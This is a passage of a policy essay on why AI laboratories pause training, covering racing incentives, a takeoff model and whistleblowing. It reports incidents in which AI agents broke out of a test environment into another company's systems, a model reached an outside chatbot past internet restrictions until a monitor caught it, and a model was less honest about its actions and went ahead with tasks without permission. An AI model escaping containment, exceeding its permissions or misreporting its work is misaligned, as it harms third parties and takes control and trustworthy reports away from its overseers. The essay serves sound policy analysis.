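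Real pauses are also usually temporary. A company that can restart next week loses less by pausing, but its rivals have less reason to believe that the race is over.

A rule that applies to all laboratories could remove the need for any one of them to stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff", a period of very fast AI progress. With illustrative numbers, three competing laboratories pass through it in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of resources they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory slows the takeoff much less, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up.

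An engineer deciding whether to halt a training run might reason the same way. If she thinks a rival will soon train a similar model, she may conclude that halting would only delay the danger, and that she would be risking her job for a smaller benefit. This worry is reasonable for dangers that any company's model could cause, but it is a poor reason not to report a fault in her own company's security, since a rival's run would not cause the accident that fault could lead to.

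### What outsiders could see of the 2026 pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited early evidence that the company's next model might have critical hacking abilities.

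OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that, according to OpenAI, an automated monitor detected the problem, and that training resumed on 1 October.

Outsiders could learn from these accounts roughly when OpenAI paused and what reason it gave, but not who had asked for a pause, whether anyone had asked earlier and been refused, or whether the decision came from a worried researcher or from executives responding to a public embarrassment. OpenAI noticed the September problem through the monitor, but outsiders could not tell who decided that it justified a pause.

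OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission. The company acted on the researchers' concerns, but testing the model was presumably part of their job, so they may have risked much less than an engineer who objects to a run outside her own responsibilities. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by abandoning the model, since it hoped to train future versions from the same base.

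Outsiders could not distinguish a company that received two requests to stop and granted both from one that received forty and granted two. Under SB 53, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027, of the reports that covered employees have made to the state. The summary will not count concerns that stayed inside a company or employees who decided to say nothing.
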